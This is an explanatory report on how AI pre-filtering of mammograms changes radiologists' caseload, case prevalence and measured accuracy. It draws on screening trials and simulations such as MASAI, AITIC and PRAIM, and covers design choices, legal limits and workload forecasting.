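# How AI pre-filtering changes the caseload and accuracy of human reviewers

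## What an AI filter does to a review queue

In AI pre-filtering, an artificial intelligence system scores every case before people judge it, and the score determines whether a person looks at the case, how many people do, or how soon. Hospitals use the method on X-ray images, banks on card payments, and security teams on network alerts. Most cases in these queues are harmless, a few matter a great deal, and trained staff are scarce. A reviewer (in mammography, a reader) is a person who judges a case after the AI has scored it. An AI filter is the scoring system together with the rule that routes cases by score.

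Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, reports that the evidence of AI's benefit in perceptual tasks is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, the two fields with randomised trials. Screening programmes also follow women for years, so many missed cancers are eventually found.

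In an early test of filtering, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* that closing every exam with an AI score of 5 or less out of 10 would roughly halve radiologists' reading workload but miss 7% of the cancers. Many Swedish regions have since begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, although in the Swedish trial of the method at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Closing cases without human review remains contentious. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British radiation rules forbid it for now because a human must sign every report.

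### A thousand mammograms without AI

Data from Norway's national mammography screening programme show the review queue before any AI filtering. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) covers exams from ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021. The figures below scale its counts down to 1,000 exams.

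Norway's screening programme uses double reading, in which two radiologists independently score each breast on a mammogram from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the exam goes to a consensus meeting. About 88 of every 1,000 exams reach that meeting, and the programme then recalls 32 women for further tests. Six of them have breast cancer, and the other 26 recalls are false alarms.

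Two more women among the 1,000 have an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. (The Norwegian count also includes a few women whom the programme recalled, cleared, and later found to have cancer.) Adding these to the six gives a prevalence (the share of cases that are truly positive) of about 7.7 per 1,000, or one exam in 131.

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the process flags. In the full Norwegian data, screening found 5,977 cancers and another 1,812 were interval cancers, so sensitivity is 5,977 / (5,977 + 1,812) = 76.7%. This somewhat understates the radiologists' performance, because it counts every interval cancer as a miss and some of those tumours grew quickly after the screen. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that the process clears, here about 97%. Psychologists often use "sensitivity" for a different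 quantity, as Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, but this report uses the medical meaning throughout.

### The same thousand behind a filter

An AI score ranks exams by how suspicious the software rates them. Hovda and colleagues used a product called Vara, which scores exams from 0 to 1. Another product, Transpara, scores them from 1 to 10 and is designed to give each score to about a tenth of all exams, as Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran Transpara on 99,489 Norwegian exams. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 90% received the top score, but even among exams with that score, only 6.7% belonged to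 women with cancer.

To turn a score into a filter, someone must pick a threshold, the score at which a case changes route. Suppose the programme closes the 70% of exams with the lowest scores. These 700 exams are the filtered-out cases, and the 300 that still go to radiologists are the remaining queue. Radiologists had originally judged every exam without AI, so the counts from Hovda and colleagues show what each group contained.

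| Per 1,000 exams | Exams | Cancers found by readers | Interval cancers | Prevalence | Readers' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.77% | 76.7% |
| Filtered-out cases | 700 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.10% | 14.6% |
| Remaining queue | 300 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 2.3% | 83.2% |

The radiologists now encounter a cancer once in 43 exams instead of once in 131. About one in every 1,000 women whose exams the filter closes has a cancer, a false omission rate of 0.10%. Radiologists had missed most of those cancers too.

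Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers. If the programme closed only half of the exams, it would miss 0.4% of the cancers that radiologists find at screening. At 70% it would miss 1.8%, and at 90% it would miss 7.1%.

### Changed cases, changed judgement, changed evidence

In the last column of the table, sensitivity in the remaining queue is 83%, compared with 77% for all exams, even though the radiologists did nothing differently. It is higher only because the filter removed a group of cancers that readers nearly always missed. For the programme as a whole, sensitivity would have fallen slightly, to about 75%, because readers would no longer have seen the few cancers they did find in that group.

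The filter also changes which healthy women are in the queue. Those who remain have mammograms that look suspicious to the software, and many of these look suspicious to people as well. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored 114,229 past American mammograms with Mirai, an open-source risk model, and asked what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the 75% with the lowest scores. Based on the paper's counts, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 91.9% on all exams. When the same readings are counted only for exams above the threshold, sensitivity rises to 89.7% and specificity falls to 88.1%.

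Reviewers also catch more cancers and raise more false alarms when they become readier to call a case positive. A hospital that compared its radiologists' results before and after installing such a filter might therefore conclude that their standards had changed, when only their caseload had. The fair baseline is their old readings of the cases the filter would have kept. Only a difference from that baseline is evidence that the reviewers themselves changed.

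An AI filter may well change how reviewers judge cases. Wolfe reports that their decision criterion, how much evidence they demand before calling a case positive, can shift when positives become more common. Their discriminability (d′), how well they separate positives from negatives whatever the criterion, may fall with fatigue or rise with better concentration. The AI's opinion may also sway reviewers if they can see it. One way is automation bias, which means following an automated suggestion when it is wrong. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who signs off a mammogram as negative because the software marked nothing, and so misses a small tumour. Another is anchoring, which means giving a first piece of information too much weight against later evidence. In the paper's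 example, a radiologist notices worrying features but drops the concern after seeing a low AI score. Both examples are illustrations and don't show how often such errors happen.

Even with good data, it can be hard to separate the effect of case selection from changes in reviewers' behaviour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose to use software that tagged some exams as normal. The median reading took 16 seconds for a tagged exam and 30 seconds for one on which the AI gave no verdict. Tagged exams are easier, which must explain part of the difference. But the tag was visible in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images, so trust in the tag may also have saved some time, though reading times alone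 cannot show how much.

A filter that closes exams without human review also makes its own errors harder to measure. In the German study, radiologists still read the tagged exams, and in the AI-supported group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them. Had the software closed those exams, the 20 women would have received negative results. Their cancers would have surfaced later, through symptoms or at the next screen, and until then the filter would have appeared to make no errors. This is a form of verification bias, an error in measured accuracy that arises when only some cases have their true status checked. Nash and colleagues note that discrepancy audits, a routine hospital safeguard, also stop working when no radiologist reports the case, because they depend on that report.

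Old screening data is also incomplete. Eisemann and colleagues point out that when the AI flags an exam that both radiologists cleared years ago, it usually remains unknown whether the woman had cancer at the time, because nobody recalled her.

### What supporters and critics expect

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal exams. Bernstein and colleagues describe the aim of pre-filtering as safely excluding most of these so that radiologists can concentrate on the suspicious ones. Supporters argue that if radiologists' attention is the limiting factor, their accuracy on the remaining exams should rise.

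Their data also show how many more cancers radiologists would have to catch in the remaining exams to offset those the filter removes. With 75% of exams closed, the filter would have removed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed only 66 cancers in the remaining exams, so even perfect reading of those exams could not have made up the loss. With a lower threshold that closed 36% of exams, the filter would have removed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. They had missed 129 in the remaining exams, so catching about a quarter of those would have been enough to break even. It is unknown whether radiologists would catch that many more if they had fewer exams to read. Bernstein and colleagues had to assume values for this improvement, and tried a range from 10% to 70%.

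The trial evidence is encouraging but does not isolate this mechanism. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity in the Swedish MASAI trial was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with ordinary double reading. But the AI also marked suspicious spots for the readers, which could explain much of the gain.

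Critics expect the remaining queue to tire reviewers. Nash and colleagues, who also see the case for saving time, warn that a list of complex or subtle findings could increase fatigue and error. They add that regularly seeing normal images keeps radiologists confident in calling an image normal, and that trainees need such images to learn from. In *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) similarly argue that the many normal exams in screening let radiologists recalibrate. Their review of the evidence on AI and burnout found two large Chinese surveys with opposite results. Critics also argue that if reviewers defer to the AI's score, their judgement adds less to the filter than the staffing plan assumes.

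Both expectations could prove right, because the effects would appear over different timescales. Reviewers' concentration should improve within weeks, but their skill might take years to fade. A trial that compares two groups of women screened over about twenty months is poorly suited to detecting such a slow decline.

### The decisions a designer faces

The designer makes these choices roughly in the order below, because the early ones set the conditions for the later ones. The designer may still need to revisit the threshold after seeing results from a pilot.

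1. What may the filter do with a low-scoring case? It can close the case, send it to one reader instead of two, or move it down the queue. Closing requires an agreed meaning of "normal", which chest radiology, for one, still lacks.
2. How much work will remain, counted in reviewers' time as well as in cases?
3. Where should the thresholds sit? This sets both the number of positives that nobody will review and the prevalence that reviewers will face.
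4. Do the AI and the reviewers miss the same cases? A closed case that reviewers would also have missed adds no new error, while one that they would have caught does.
5. How will reviewers' standards move at the new prevalence, and is that movement welcome?
6. What should reviewers see of the AI's judgement, and when? The German software showed its "normal" tag before the reading, but held back its warnings until a radiologist had called the exam unsuspicious.
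7. How long should people work on the harder queue before a break or a change of task?
8. Which normal cases should go back to reviewers and trainees to maintain their skill?
9. How many filtered-out cases should people check, and how should the programme choose them? Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection.

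## Choosing which cases people no longer read

The first design decision is what to do with low-scoring cases. In European breast screening programmes, two people usually read each case, so a filter can remove one reader, remove both, or keep both and change only what they see and when. The table describes five designs in these terms.

| Design | Low scores | Higher scores | What people still do |
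|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | One radiologist reads the exam | Two radiologists read the exam | Read every exam, mostly without a second opinion |
| Closing | The software closes the exam | Two radiologists read the exam | Read only the remaining queue |
| Decision referral | The software closes the exam | Radiologists read the middle scores, and the software recalls women with the highest | Judge the uncertain exams |
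| Normal tag and safety net | Radiologists read the exam under a "normal" tag | Radiologists read the exam unaided, and an alert appears if they clear one with a very high score | Read every exam, and accept or reject alerts |
| Reordering | Radiologists read the exam later | Radiologists read the exam sooner | Read every exam |

In most live tests, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images shown to readers. These marks are separate from the filter, and they make almost every result below harder to interpret.

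### One reader instead of two

MASAI, the Swedish trial, enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Once the images existed, the hospital's image archive assigned each exam at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened to an exam in the AI group:

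1. Transpara scored the exam from 1 to 10.
2. Exams with scores of 1 to 9 went to a worklist for one radiologist. Exams with a score of 10 went to a worklist for two, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.
3. The radiologist knew the score from the start and read the images without marks. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then looked again with the marks switched on.
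4. The 1% of exams with the highest scores carried an extra flag. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent the exam to a consensus meeting.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The same 16 radiologists read both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read. The software failed to produce a score for 0.8% of exams, and two radiologists read those as usual.

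An interim analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows how sharply the score sorted the exams.

| AI score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Exams per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists read 92% of exams alone and gave the other 8% a second reading. That 8% contained 85% of the cancers they found. The 490 exams with the extra flag, about 1.2% of the total, contained 136 cancers, more than half of those found.

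Closing all exams with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed three-quarters of the exams from the queue but missed six of the detected cancers. Radiologists also used information that the score did not contain. Of the 440 women they recalled after a single reading, 114 were recalled because of symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. A programme that closes exams on the image score alone needs another way to recall those women.

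*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the saving in readings in the full trial. Gommers and colleagues later added two years of follow-up.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
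| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. The main question was whether this would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of at most 20%. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper end is just within that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial makes a large loss of safety unlikely, but it doesn't establish a reduction, because the interval also allows for an 18% increase.

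The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and only slightly from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so unless the difference is due to chance, the 65 additional diagnoses must be cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screen or would never have caused trouble, and finding the harmless ones raises measured sensitivity without helping the women who have them.

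Two findings make it less likely that harmless cancers are the main explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread from where they began, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. The next screening round should help settle the question, because a control group with more undiagnosed tumours should have more cancers detected then.

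MASAI supports having one experienced radiologist, rather than two, read mammograms with low AI scores, based on evidence from one reading centre, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. It offers less guidance for a programme whose readers are mostly new.

### Closing exams with low scores

The main live test of closing exams without a human reading is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that covered 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) describes how every exam went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam independently without AI. In the AI strategy, exams that the AI system Transpara classed as low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

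This paired design applies both strategies to the same exams, so differences between groups of women cannot affect the comparison. Under the standard strategy, people still read every woman's exam, and they caught cancers in some exams that the AI strategy would have closed without a human reading.

The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. AITIC failed on one of its three primary outcomes, noninferiority of the recall rate, which required that recalls not rise by more than a margin set beforehand. The trial paper's abstract says the recall rate "was not noninferior" and was 14.8% higher, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that it achieved noninferiority.

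For every 1,000 women screened in Córdoba, the AI strategy found one more cancer than the standard strategy and recalled about seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer. In MASAI, the increases were about 1.4 cancers and 1.5 recalls. Córdoba therefore had far more extra recalls for each additional cancer, but the share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis stayed the same because the standard strategy already produced many false alarms.

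The cancers that the AI strategy missed matter more for judging the filter. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's manufacturer ScreenPoint Medical, reports 11 cancers missed with the AI and 54 missed without it. These figures don't fit the detection rates. A rise from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 among 31,301 women is a net gain of about 30 cancers, so if the AI strategy found 54 that standard reading missed, standard reading must have found about 24 that the AI strategy missed. The figure of 11 probably covers only the exams that the software closed, with radiologists missing the rest in the remaining queue. If so, about one in every 1,800 exams that the filter closed contained a detectable cancer, and in ten of the 11 cases only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer.

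AITIC can't compare interval cancers between the strategies because every woman went through both, so if a woman develops cancer a year later, both strategies missed it.

The results also differed between imaging methods. In ordinary mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. In tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to show the breast in layers, neither changed noticeably even though the workload fell by 65.5%. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shorter queue by itself makes radiologists more accurate, because the tomosynthesis subgroup had only 13,968 exams and a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

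Researchers have tested closing cases on a larger scale in chest radiology, though with less reliable follow-up. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in which software closed between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays, and estimated an overall sensitivity of 97.8%. Performance was much worse on at least one dataset, of about a million X-rays from India, where software closed 99.8% and missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones.

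The one large study under routine conditions, also led by Vasilev, covered 575,549 X-rays, of which the software closed 54.8%. The review lists 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms. If that were right, 45% of a general screening population would have had an abnormal X-ray, but the review elsewhere gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The analysis seems to have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software held back. The perfect specificity is therefore not informative, though the figure for missed cases may still be.

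Closing cases by machine is older than current AI. Some cervical screening laboratories used scanners that set aside a share of slides as needing no human review. In the British MAVARIC trial, fully manual reading of slides found more of the precancerous changes than machine-assisted reading did. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme uses software to pick out retinal photographs with no sign of disease, so human graders can concentrate on the rest.

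### Letting the software settle both extremes

Decision referral uses two thresholds. The software closes an exam if its score is below the lower threshold, and recalls the woman without waiting for a radiologist if the score is above the upper one. People read the exams with scores in between.

This produces a different queue from closing low scores alone, because reviewers no longer see the obvious cancers or the obvious normals. In the interim MASAI counts, radiologists found cancer in 0.6% of all exams. If the software had closed the exams with scores of 1 to 7, prevalence in the remaining queue, counting only cancers found at screening, would have been 2.6%. If it had also recalled the women whose exams carried the extra flag, readers would have had a shorter queue of 8,736 exams with 102 cancers, a prevalence of 1.2%. The cancers left in that queue would have been the ones that were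 harder for the software to classify.

The evidence for this design comes from simulations on old exams. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential German version. The software closed only exams that it classed as normal with high confidence and referred the others to a radiologist, who did not see its classification. If it classed an exam as suspicious with high confidence, it triggered a safety net.

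Two Danish simulations kept double reading for the middle group. The earlier one, by Lauritzen and colleagues, used 114,421 exams. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, report that detected cancers would have fallen slightly, from 791 to 779, and recalls would have fallen from 2,898 to 2,357. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports 62.6% less reading and 25.1% fewer false positives for the same simulation.

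*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to cut the number of readings by about half on the same 249,402 exams. The AI product Lunit replaced the first reader, replaced the second reader, or decided the exams it scored as lowest and highest risk.

- Replacing the first reader left sensitivity about the same, but sent more exams to arbitration, where a further radiologist resolves a disagreement.
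- Replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points. The second readers in that region were more experienced, so the programme lost its better reader.
- Settling both extremes raised sensitivity by 1.3 points and reduced arbitration.

The advantage of decision referral in this comparison depends on counting an interval cancer as found whenever the software would have recalled the woman. Old data can't show whether follow-up tests would have revealed the tumour. In all three scenarios, the simulated workflow found fewer of the cancers that radiologists had originally found, and more of those that had become interval cancers. Elhakim and colleagues also chose the thresholds partly on the exams they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate it.

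### A "normal" tag and a later warning

The German PRAIM study tested a milder form of decision referral, in which radiologists still read and decided every exam, including those the software tagged "normal". If a radiologist cleared an exam whose score exceeded the upper threshold, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, and the radiologist then confirmed or changed the assessment.

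In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues let each of 119 radiologists choose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI viewer or their existing software, rather than assigning the viewer at random. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one reader had used the AI viewer.

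The researchers had not foreseen that some radiologists, who were free to choose between viewers, would read all the exams tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switch to their old software for the rest. They switched because annotations did not transfer well between viewers, which made consensus meetings awkward, and because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. This skewed the groups by moving easy exams into the AI group, where 59.4% were tagged "normal", compared with 53.3% in the control group.

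Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated the probability, *e*, that each exam's readers would use the AI, based on who they were and whether the exam had a "normal" tag. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each exam in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each exam in the control group a weight of *e*. The comparison therefore depends mostly on exams that could easily have fallen into either group, and little on exams from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.

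After the weighting correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% more with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results depend heavily on the weighting. In the raw counts, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group, and recalls were 16% higher.

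The correction is reasonable, and the researchers tested it in several ways. They first ran simulations to find a method that could remove this bias. They also analysed a placebo intervention, which should have shown no effect, and estimated a difference of 0.8%. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a leftover bias half the size of the reported benefit would be hard to rule out. A randomised trial like MASAI doesn't need this correction.

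More than half of the additional cancers detected in PRAIM were in situ cancers, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

The safety net left a clear trail through the AI group:

1. The software's score was high enough to trigger it in 3,959 exams.
2. In 2,233 of them the radiologist had cleared the exam and so saw the alert.
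3. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and changed their assessment.
4. The programme recalled 541 of those women.
5. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of them.

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, which may be slightly too strong because a second radiologist also read each exam and might have spotted the cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. The researchers plan two to three years of follow-up to find out.

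The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used a related design, but its software flagged exams much more readily. It flagged 1,345 exams, or 12.4%, for an additional human review. Reviewers recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer. That is about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, close to the German figure of 0.8. But the British reviewers examined 122 flagged exams for each cancer found, compared with 11 for the German radiologists. Most of the British reviews were quick, and in a simulation, a stricter threshold cut the flagged exams to 896 but missed one of the 11 cancers.

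PRAIM also simulated closing the exams tagged "normal" without a human reading. In the AI group, this would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those exams, but spared 1,885 women a recall that found nothing. In the weighted analysis, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15.0% lower, with 56.7% of exams needing no reader.

That looks better than AITIC's live result, partly because of how the simulation works. It deletes the radiologists' judgements on the closed exams and keeps their judgements on the others unchanged. Radiologists who read only the suspicious exams all day might judge them differently. The simulation also leaves out any cancers among the tagged exams that both the software and the radiologists missed.

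### Changing only the order

Reordering carries the least risk of missing a cancer, since people still read every exam under the programme's normal rules. Its benefit is speed. UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026) describes a system that, soon after a mammogram, identifies the women most likely to have cancer. They can then have further imaging, an evaluation and sometimes a biopsy on the same day, whereas women with abnormal mammograms often wait weeks.

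MASAI also included some reordering. Its worklist flagged the exams with the highest scores so that radiologists could read them promptly. More than one in four of these exams had cancer, so reading this small group promptly means a short wait for a large share of all diagnoses.

Reordering cases does not reduce the number that people read. It does mean that reviewers see many positive cases early in the day and very few later. There is much less evidence on this design than on the others, and it concerns waiting times more than accuracy.

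### Comparing the designs

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies published up to January 2024, covering about a million exams, and grouped them by the AI's role in the workflow. Their "triage" group combines single reading of low scores, closing, and decision referral. A ratio of 1 means the same result as conventional reading.

| Role of the AI | Cancer detection ratio (95% interval) | Recall ratio (95% interval) | Initial readings |
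|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by score | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 44–70% fewer in most studies |
| Replaces one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | About half in most studies |
| Marks on images only | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Unchanged |

Triage performed best, with equal detection, fewer recalls and much less reading. But only two of the 13 studies were prospective, and most of the others were simulations, whose method determines much of the triage result in advance. Sossavi and colleagues observe that the triage studies agree closely on detection because each set its threshold to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity.

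The fall in recalls also results largely from how the simulations work. They close some exams without a human reading and reuse the old readings for the rest, so neither recalls nor detected cancers can rise. In an American simulation of this kind, detected cancers fell from 173 to 172 and recalls from 1,897 to 1,707. In a Swedish one, detected cancers fell from 127 to 121 and recalls from 532 to 415. Neither simulation accounted for how radiologists might read differently with a shorter queue.

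In live use, recalls have not reliably fallen. They rose by 14.8% in AITIC and by 8% in MASAI, although the MASAI increase could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a later review, found recalls about a fifth lower in a Danish programme and in an American tomosynthesis practice, somewhat higher in a Spanish programme, and roughly level in three other studies, including MASAI and PRAIM. It attributes the variation more to the choice of threshold and how disagreements are handled than to the algorithm. Planners take a considerable risk if they budget for fewer recalls because simulations predict them.

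The results of replacing one reader with AI also depend on how a programme handles disagreements. If it recalls a woman whenever either the AI or the radiologist is suspicious, there are many more false alarms. Most programmes would use arbitration instead, which moves work to another stage. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports 46% fewer readings at two British centres, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one and 22% at the other. The centre with the smaller rise already sent every proposed recall to arbitration, so the AI added fewer new arbitrations there.

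### Why the trials can't isolate the filter

Detection rose in all three of the main live studies, but a filter that closes exams or removes a reader cannot find a cancer by itself. The increase must have come from a change affecting the exams people still read, and the trials made several such changes at once.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists in the AI group read most exams alone, knew every score, saw the AI's marks on exams with scores of 8 and above, and had instructions to recall most women in the top 1%. Lång and colleagues combined these elements deliberately because they expected that knowing the risk would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. The combination isn't a drawback for a screening programme that wants to adopt all of it, but a bank or hospital can't tell from the overall result what filtering alone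 would do.

A cleaner experiment would have four groups: filtering with marks, filtering without marks, marks without filtering, and neither. None of these studies used that design.

Further analysis of MASAI could get part of the way. The software did not score the control group's exams during the trial, but Lång told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running it on them. Researchers can then compare exams with similar scores in the two groups:

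- At scores of 1 to 7, neither group had marks. A difference there would reflect single reading and knowledge of the score.
- At a score of 10, both groups had two readers. A difference there would reflect the marks, the score and the recall instruction.
- At scores of 8 and 9, the number of readers and the marks both changed, so the causes would remain mixed.

Even this comparison would not separate the marks from knowledge of the score, because no radiologist saw the marks without also knowing the score.

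PRAIM gives a rough indication of how much the marks contributed. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses among 260,739 women, or 0.8 per 1,000, while the estimated total gain was 1.0 per 1,000. The difference between these rates is unreliable because the first comes from a raw count and the second from the weighted analysis. Still, alerts with marks could account for most of the benefit, with little coming from the "normal" tag or better use of the time it saved.

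In AITIC, readers had fewer exams to read and also had AI support when reading them. The trial can therefore show at most that leaving nearly two-thirds of exams unread by people did not cancel out the benefit of that support.

New trials are adding data but may not provide a cleaner comparison. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a randomised trial comparing AI plus radiologists to the usual two radiologists. Under the rule in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, one radiologist reads exams with scores of 1 to 7, two read the others, and any exam above 9.8 automatically goes to a consensus meeting. This again changes several parts of the process at once. England launched a trial of AI-assisted screening in November 2026 that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's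 largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Legal limits on closing a case without a human

All three live studies kept a radiologist on every exam, even in Spain, where the standard reading ran alongside the AI strategy. Regulation is one reason. Britain, for example, requires a human to sign every radiology report. Elhakim and colleagues rated decision referral the best of their three scenarios but recommended replacing only the first reader, because Danish national guidelines don't allow a programme to replace both readers.

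A product's approval can impose a separate limit. ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara's American clearance and European certification cover its use as an aid for physicians reading the images, but not autonomous use or ruling out cancer. A programme that used Transpara to close exams would exceed the product's approved purpose, even if national screening rules permitted this.

Single reading avoids most of these difficulties. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet established medicolegal requirements, while the legal status of AI as the only reader remains uncertain. Gommers, first author of the final MASAI results, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

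Where the law comes to allow a filter to close exams unread, regulators will probably attach conditions. A radiologist looking for cancer also notices a blurred image or a badly positioned breast, and that check is lost when a filter closes the exam. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme closes exams this way.

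## Estimating the work that remains

Before launch, a programme can forecast how many cases will still reach reviewers, how many of those will be positive, and how long they will take. The forecast requires the filter's scores, the reviewers' decisions and their reading times for a recent set of cases. A filter that removes 60% of cases removes a smaller share of the work, because the cases it removes take less time to review.

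### How common positives become

Let *p* be the prevalence among all cases, *f* the share of all cases that the filter closes, and *m* the share of positives that it closes with them. Out of *N* cases, *pN* are positive. The filter leaves *N*(1 − *f*) cases, of which *pN*(1 − *m*) are positive, so the prevalence in the remaining queue is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

In the AI group of PRAIM, the German study, the software tagged 154,891 of 260,739 exams as normal, so *f* is 59.4%. Radiologists found 1,679 cancers in the group, or 6.4 per 1,000 exams. Only 20 were in tagged exams, so *m* is 1.2%. If the software had closed the tagged exams, the prevalence in the remaining queue would have been 6.44 × 0.988 / 0.406 = 15.7 per 1,000, or one cancer in 64 exams instead of one in 155.

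The prevalence depends mostly on *f*. With the same share of exams closed, a filter that missed no cancers would have given a prevalence of 15.9 per 1,000, and one that missed 10% of cancers would have given 14.3. A planner can therefore forecast prevalence well even with a poor estimate of *m*, but a prevalence that matches the forecast is no evidence that the filter misses few cancers.

A programme that filters every exam should plan with the combined figures for both PRAIM groups, because the AI group had more than its share of easy exams. Eisemann and colleagues report that the software tagged 56.7% of all exams and that these contained 45 of the 2,881 cancers. The remaining queue therefore had 14.2 cancers per 1,000 exams.

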